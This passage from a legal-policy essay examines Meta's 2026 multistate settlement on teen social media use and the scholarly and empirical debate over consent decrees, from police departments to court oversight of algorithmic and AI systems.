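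Competitors are involved because a teenager locked out of Instagram at 8 p.m. can open TikTok. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta argues that teenagers who face a restriction on one app "simply move to another". If that is true, a limit on Meta alone costs the company advertising income and does little to help teenagers sleep. Rules shared by all the apps would help teenagers and spare Meta a competitive disadvantage. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, agreed that one company's voluntary action is not enough, but wondered "why it took a courtroom to get Meta there".

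The condition gives the states a strong incentive to pursue Google and TikTok. A deal with both would bring in about $10.6 billion from them and release Meta's $5.3 billion, for a total of nearly $16 billion. The two companies have much less reason to volunteer. Calvert describes the arrangement as an off-ramp from future lawsuits, but it would cost each of them about $5.3 billion before any state has proved a claim. If they refused, Meta would also remain under the stricter rules until 2031, while their own users could stay as long as they like. Only a credible threat of litigation would make a deal more attractive to them. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, said after the settlement that the states "will not stand down".

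A law imposing equivalent rules on the whole industry would also satisfy the condition on conduct and so move Meta to the one-hour limit. It is less clear how a law could release the money, since an ordinary safety statute would not require Google to pay $5.3 billion into a settlement fund.

Industry-wide adoption, even if achieved, might not last. Bansal and Hendrix describe a clause on new competitors under which it can lapse if a similar app attracts at least five million teenage users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it for four months in a row. The clause protects Meta from a rival that nobody foresaw in 2026, but it also means that one popular new app could undo stricter rules that every older company was following.

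### Objections from those outside the deal

EPIC doubts how much of the settlement is new. It points out that a growing number of states already impose most of these requirements by law, and that many of them overlap with Teen Accounts, the protections Meta introduced on Instagram in 2024. On this view, the states mainly secured a promise from Meta to deliver what it already claimed to offer. The Wisconsin Department of Justice calls the changes more comprehensive than any a court had previously ordered. These claims can both be true, because Meta could previously have withdrawn or weakened Teen Accounts at any time, and it now needs a parent's decision or a judge's permission to relax the main limits. But making an existing feature compulsory will not help teenagers more than the feature already did, unless Meta had been running it badly.

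Earlier in August, New Mexico had won a judgment in its own case about harm to young people. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the multistate settlement was weaker than what his state had won. But the settlement is stronger on oversight, since New Mexico could not get an independent auditor from its court order, according to Swift. A judgment after trial can also be appealed, whereas Meta agreed to the multistate terms.

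The price drew criticism from several sides. Calvert reports the complaint that Meta is paying too little for a company of its value, and Jackson puts the cost at about three months' profit. The guaranteed sum is roughly 6% of the $200 billion that the four states were seeking in their trial alone. Plaintiffs often ask for far more than they expect, so that percentage is a poor guide to what a jury or judge would have awarded, but the size of the claim does suggest that Meta risked a large loss by continuing. State officials call the deal the biggest consumer protection win since the tobacco settlements of the 1990s, according to News From The States.

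Calvert also reports the charge of "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning that Meta helped write rules that may end up binding its competitors. The terms give this charge some support. Meta negotiated the time limits and age checks for two years, and the agreement now rewards the states for extending them to Google and TikTok, neither of which took part. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, presented the agreement as a new set of rules for teenagers' use of social media and asked the two companies to make the same commitments. Meta may be right that common rules would work better, even if it wants them for selfish reasons.

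James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thinks Meta also wanted the settlement to stop the flood of lawsuits over addictive design, and that it won't. The settlement ended only the claims of the governments that signed it, and thousands of individuals and school districts are still suing.

### Progress by December 2026

Within hours of settling, Meta published an open letter asking TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. Neither company replied to Fortune's questions that day, and neither appears to have accepted the terms since. In early November, AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) still described the full $18 billion as a sum Meta would "potentially" pay.

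The states and Meta also do not seem to have announced an auditor. If they have not chosen one, nobody has yet used the raw data access the states obtained, and the new system of checks may go live before the auditor has a work plan. There is no public evidence of a breach, but few of the duties have fallen due. The main product changes are due in late February 2027. From then on, any parent will be able to check whether a teenager's account closes after two hours and whether a second account stays open.

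## The dispute over governing by settlement

If the states and Meta disagree about an age check in 2033, a federal trial judge will have to decide. Law professors have argued since the 1970s about whether judges should have this role and whether a negotiated decree is a sound basis for it. They were thinking of schools, prisons and police forces, and most of the statistical evidence concerns police forces.

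### Judges as supervisors

In a traditional lawsuit, two private parties argue about a past event, and the court's work ends when the loser pays. The Harvard law professor Abram Chayes argued in *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976) that many federal cases no longer looked like this. In these cases, the parties were large, shifting groups, the dispute concerned how officials ran a school system or a prison, and the case led to a partly negotiated decree that kept the judge involved for years.

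Chayes thought judges had some advantages over the officials who would otherwise do this work. A judge has to answer a complaint, whereas an agency can ignore it. Opposing lawyers have good reasons to look for facts, and the judge can appoint experts to assess them. Judges also hear cases on many subjects in a fairly random order, so an industry has less chance of winning over a judge than of winning over its own regulator.

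The legal philosopher Lon Fuller had called judges' management of institutions parasitic. He argued that people respect judges for deciding cases by law, and that a judge who manages institutions uses up that respect. Chayes answered that every branch of government has always exercised a mixture of powers. He also thought that the poor, the unorganized and others whom a judge might overlook would do no better before a legislature or a bureaucracy. He was less confident about judges' expertise, asking whether a "relatively unspecialized trial judge" could make the predictions that a complicated decree requires, and he described his own evidence as impressionistic.

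### What a settlement leaves undecided

Owen Fiss of Yale agreed that lawsuits should serve public ends, and he objected to settling them for that reason. *Against Settlement* (Fiss, 1984) compared settlement to plea bargaining. A poor plaintiff who cannot wait for the money accepts less than a judgment would bring, and someone may sign on behalf of people who never agreed. The Seventh Circuit cancelled Clearview's class settlement on much the same ground, because nobody had represented the people who would receive the smallest share.

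A settlement also leaves the judge without findings of fact. When a party later asks to change the decree, the judge has to work out what the original danger was. In Fiss's example, the 1920 decree against the meatpackers, a judge in 1960 had to reconstruct what the industry had been like in 1920 to decide whether it had changed enough to justify modifying the decree.

Fiss added that judges hesitate to punish officials for breaking what looks like a private bargain. The contempt rulings in Memphis and Idaho partly support this, since both judges found a breach but imposed no fine. The heavy fines on Arizona, by contrast, enforced an order issued after a trial.

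His deepest objection was that courts exist to interpret the law, and a settlement deprives them of a chance to do so. The housing case against Meta ended without a ruling on whether software that skews an advertisement's audience breaks the Fair Housing Act.

Fiss expected critics to reply that most lawsuits are ordinary quarrels, for which a compromise is good enough. He answered that a desegregation suit and a car accident suit each count as one case but are not equally important. A stronger objection is that a trial may achieve less than a settlement, because a consent decree may include terms that a judge could not impose. Even after ruling against Meta in the housing case, a judge would have had trouble ordering the company to invent its Variance Reduction System.

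Some observers thought defendants comply better with orders they have agreed to. Fiss suspected that such orders simply require less of them. Meta's record fits his suspicion. It met its targets in every published test of its housing advertisements, but it had proposed those targets itself.

### Binding the next mayor

Ross Sandler and David Schoenbrod negotiated decrees as plaintiffs' lawyers before they turned against the practice in a 2003 book, *Democracy by Decree*. *From Status to Contract and Back Again* (Sandler and Schoenbrod, 2007) restates their argument. They argue that the plaintiffs' lawyers want the broadest improvement they can get, while the agency's officials want to protect their favourite ideas from budget cuts. These negotiators, whom the book calls the "controlling group", trade until the plan includes promises that no law requires.

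Sandler (2005) told the Senate that a duty to provide children's health care can grow into a duty to look for eligible children by telephone, mail and home visits. Once a judge signs a consent order, the next governor has to obey it too. If a term proves unworkable, officials usually have to accept another term to get the plaintiffs' consent to change it.

The two authors want judges to begin with a "bill of wrongs", a list of the violations that actually occurred, and to refuse terms that go beyond it. Officials could change a term if they had a reasonable justification. The decree would end on a fixed date unless the plaintiffs showed they still needed it. Under those rules, the 1978 Memphis decree would have been much narrower, and it might well have expired before the police opened their fake Facebook account.

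In *Sir, Yes, Sir!*, a review of the book, Tushnet (2003) called it "deeply confused". He argued that most of the decrees it attacks enforce statutes, so the judge is carrying out the wishes of one elected body, Congress, against another, and that voters can still punish the mayor who signed. Tushnet also thought the book's own stories undercut its argument. The book claims that plaintiffs' lawyers can veto changes to a decree, but in its example New York's housing authority wanted to evict drug dealers faster, and a judge allowed it after three days of testimony.

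Tushnet is persuasive about terms that a statute requires, but his answer is weaker for promises that go beyond the statute, which a later mayor has most reason to resent.

Sandler and Schoenbrod accept that private defendants are different, because a company that promises too much bears the loss itself. Their objection therefore applies much more to Detroit, Memphis and Idaho than to RealPage or Clearview. It also applies when a company's settlement shapes the rules for outsiders, as critics say Meta's 2026 deal may do for TikTok.

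### Goals that an institution sets and revises

The Columbia law professors Charles Sabel and William Simon thought that much of this criticism described an older kind of decree. In *Destabilization Rights* (2004), they found courts moving away from long lists of fixed rules. Newer decrees set goals, required the institution to measure its performance, and let the two sides revise the goals and measures as they learned. The court's main task was to unsettle an institution that had stopped responding to ordinary political pressure.

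One of their examples was a 2002 settlement over medical care in California's prisons. The state wrote its own policies, and the two sides worked with a panel of experts to develop an audit with about 125 items. For instance, doctors had to treat a patient whose blood pressure was above 140/90, but they could choose the treatment. The state could revise a policy by notifying the prisoners' lawyers, who could challenge the change in court.

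Later events in California's prisons are strong evidence against relying on this method alone. In 2005 the judge found that a prisoner was dying needlessly about once a week, and decided to hand the medical system to a receiver. The prisons could not deliver basic care, so measuring it did not help them improve. Sabel and Simon had called their optimism cautious and said that it rested on casual observation.

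Police decrees use measurement in a similar way. A department counts each officer's uses of force and may have to look into anyone more than one standard deviation above the average for comparable officers. If the officers in a squad average four incidents a quarter, with a standard deviation of two, an officer with seven would trigger an inquiry. But if the whole squad uses too much force, the average rises and the test may not flag anyone new.

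Among the AI agreements, the housing judgment against Meta came closest to this model, but its targets stopped rising in December 2023 even though Meta's results kept improving.

### Systems that a judge cannot inspect

Chayes's doubt about unspecialized judges is more serious for software, because a judge can inspect a prison by walking through it but would learn little from looking at the millions of numbers inside a model.

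*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) traces the problem back to the railways. A government hires experts to deal with a new technology, their work becomes too complicated for outsiders to follow, and courts resort to checking whether the experts followed the right procedure. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," during a technical case about air pollution.

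Caputo writes about federal agencies' own use of AI, but his proposals could be written into a decree. An agency would keep a dossier on each system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A "material-model-change trigger" would specify which updates need a new legal process. Judges would defer to an agency only if it had audited its system against set standards. A judge would then decide whether a competent person had tested the model properly, which is easier than understanding the model.

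Judges have managed this with simple systems, as Winmill did in Idaho, but the budget formula there only added and subtracted.

Meta's housing system was a harder case. A judge who deferred to Guidehouse's audit would have missed the loophole for large advertisements that outside researchers later pointed out. Caputo expects AI to help courts question large technical records. This could make such gaps easier to find, but only in data that the defendant has handed over.

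### What happened in police departments

In 1994, after the police beating of Rodney King in Los Angeles and the riots that followed, Congress let the Justice Department sue police forces over a "pattern or practice" of violating people's rights. The department normally investigates, publishes its findings and negotiates a decree overseen by a court-appointed monitor. In *Evaluating Police Consent Decrees* (2026), PORAC, a police officers' association, raises Fiss's objection from the defendant's side, complaining that this process lets the government avoid having to prove its findings in court.

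The criminologist Li Sian Goh studied deaths caused by police in more than 900 departments from 2000 to 2016, and summarized the results for LSE (2020). The federal government had intervened in 36 of these departments. Deaths fell by 27% after the government opened an investigation. They fell by 29% under decrees with a court-appointed monitor, but did not change significantly under decrees without one.

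Goh's result is the best statistical support for monitors, though it comes from few departments, and courts did not assign monitors at random. Some of the apparent effect could also be luck rather than reform. Suppose a department averages 10 deaths a year, and investigators arrive after an unusually bad year with 14. If the next year is average, deaths fall by 29% without any reform. Using 17 years of data reduces this problem but does not remove it.

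Evidence from lawsuits is similar. In *Police Consent Decrees and Section 1983 Civil Rights Litigation*, Zachary Powell, Michele Meitl and John Worrall (2017) examined 23 places where the federal government had intervened. They estimated that the decrees may have reduced civil rights suits by 23% to 36%. Fewer suits probably mean fewer violations, but the number of suits also depends on how many victims can find a lawyer.

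The results on crime are more troubling. In *Policing the Police* (2020), Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer found that homicides and total crime fell, on average, after investigations that did not follow a notorious killing or injury by the police. After five that did, including those in Baltimore and Chicago, they estimated almost 900 extra homicides and 34,000 extra serious crimes over two years. Their main explanation is that officers stopped approaching people. In Chicago, recorded contacts with civilians fell by almost 90% in a month. But an agreement with the ACLU introduced new paperwork for street stops there at about the same time, so the investigation may not explain the whole drop.

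*Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working?*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, examined the decree that Chicago has been under since 2019 and found no appreciable effect on police conduct or public opinion of the police.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Goh's 27% figure and Devi and Fryer's estimates cover what followed an investigation, while the Chicago evaluation mostly covers a decree that began more than three years after one. Goh's 29% figure covers decrees with monitors, but the data end in 2016, before Chicago's decree began. A fall in police contact could also produce both main results, because officers who stop fewer people have fewer chances to shoot someone and may deter less crime. None of the studies can fully separate the effects of the decree from those of the scandal that led to it.

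Less is known about which reforms last. An early study of Pittsburgh, cited by Sabel and Simon, found large changes in how supervisors managed officers but could not directly measure how officers behaved on the street. In *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform*, Joshua Chanin (2015) followed several of the first police departments to leave federal oversight, including Pittsburgh's, and found mixed results.

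### When the plaintiff changes its mind

A decree also depends on the plaintiff's continued support. Fiss noted that the Justice Department negotiated a decree in Birmingham, Alabama, to end discrimination against Black people, but less than three years later backed white city employees who were challenging the resulting policy.

In December 2024, a month after Donald Trump's re-election, the U.S. Department of Justice sued Louisville and filed a proposed 248-page consent decree the same day. It filed a similar case against Minneapolis in January 2025. The investigations had followed the police killings of Breonna Taylor and George Floyd in 2020. On May 21, 2025, under new leadership, the department announced that it was dropping both cases. It accused the previous administration of relying on incomplete data and of treating statistical disparities as proof of intentional discrimination.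 Neither city was bound, because the judges had not signed the decrees.

Minneapolis opposed the dismissal, according to the City of Minneapolis' *Department of Justice investigation*. Judge Paul Magnuson (2025) granted it six days later in *United States of America v. City of Minneapolis*. He objected in a footnote that the government had never stated how often the police broke the law, and that city leaders could use the decree to blame the court for their own failures. He thought the $750,000 a year for a monitor would be better spent on hiring officers.

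Magnuson also doubted that there had ever been a real dispute, because both sides wanted the same result. The same doubt applies to many cases outside Minneapolis, since the government often files a complaint and a settlement together. If parties who have already agreed have no case for a court to hear, many consent decrees would lack a legal basis.

Louisville Public Media (2025) reported that Judge Benjamin Beaton had appeared sceptical at a hearing in the Louisville case a week before the change of administration. The city did not oppose the dismissal. Mayor Craig Greenberg said that "we see the writing on the wall", according to WDRB. Beaton dismissed the case on December 31, 2025, writing that responsibility for the police "must remain with the City's elected representatives". Sandler and Schoenbrod make a similar argument, but Louisville's elected leaders had asked Beaton to sign the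 consent decree.

A judge can refuse the government's request to delay a consent decree. In 2017, during Trump's first term, the Justice Department asked for more time before Baltimore's decree was approved. The judge called the deal "comprehensive, detailed and precise" and saw no reason to wait, according to Louisville Public Media (2024).

| | Baltimore, 2017 | Minneapolis, 2025 | Louisville, 2025 |
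|---|---|---|---|
| What the Justice Department requested | A delay | Dismissal | Dismissal |
| What the city did | Supported the decree | Opposed dismissal | Did not oppose dismissal |
| What the judge did | Approved the decree | Dismissed the case after six days | Dismissed the case after seven months |
| What the city was left with | A federal decree | A state agreement and a mayor's order | A voluntary plan |

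Louisville has hired an outside monitor, who will report publicly twice a year, but no judge can enforce the city's plan. The mayor of Minneapolis ordered officials to carry out the abandoned reforms, but a later mayor can rescind that order. A state court can still enforce Minneapolis's separate 2023 agreement with the state's human rights department.

The Justice Department also retracted its findings against the Memphis police, but the 1978 decree there was unaffected because the ACLU enforces it. A signed order is safer from reversal than a proposed one, but an agency that controls the order may still cancel it, as the FTC did with its final order against Rytr.

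### From police departments to software

Early critics of Chayes pointed out that a court can give orders to a police chief but has little control over what officers do on the street. Software removes much of this difficulty, because one change to the code can alter every later decision. The difficulty remains wherever a person acts on the software's output, as Detroit's detectives do.

Checking can also be much cheaper. Police monitors depend on officers to write reports, and they often read only a sample. Suppose a department runs 10,000 database searches a year and 20 of them are forbidden. An auditor who reads a random 100 has only about an 18% chance of finding even one:

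chance = 1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

A program that checks every entry in an automatic log would find all 20, provided the log records the reason for each search and nobody has falsified it. The defendant usually designs the log, so the decree needs to specify what goes into it.

Police decrees rely on comparing officers with their colleagues, a method that works poorly for AI systems. An officer who uses far more force than others on the same shift stands out. But if every landlord uses the same version of a tenant-screening model, any fault in it affects all of them, so comparing them won't reveal it. A decree for such a model needs an outside standard, such as the eligible ratio in the housing judgment.

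The size of the effects does not carry over either. Monitors may have cut police killings by 29%, but that is no reason to expect the same cut in false face matches. The Chicago results are still a reason to measure what a defendant stops doing. Detroit's police, for example, have no figures on how many cases went unsolved because they ran fewer face searches.

The largest difference is that a company can replace a model overnight, while a police department takes years to retrain its officers, so a report on the department from last spring still describes it fairly well. If a company replaces its model every two weeks, a reviewer who reports every four months is describing eight or nine versions, and the company may be using a newer one by the time the report arrives.

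Caputo's trigger for material changes is one answer, and Earnest's agreement with Massachusetts has a version of it, under which launching a new lending model can require an extra test. It is hard to decide how large a change must be to trigger a test. Few defendants would agree to pay for a full audit of every minor update, but a series of small updates, each exempt from testing, can add up to a different system.
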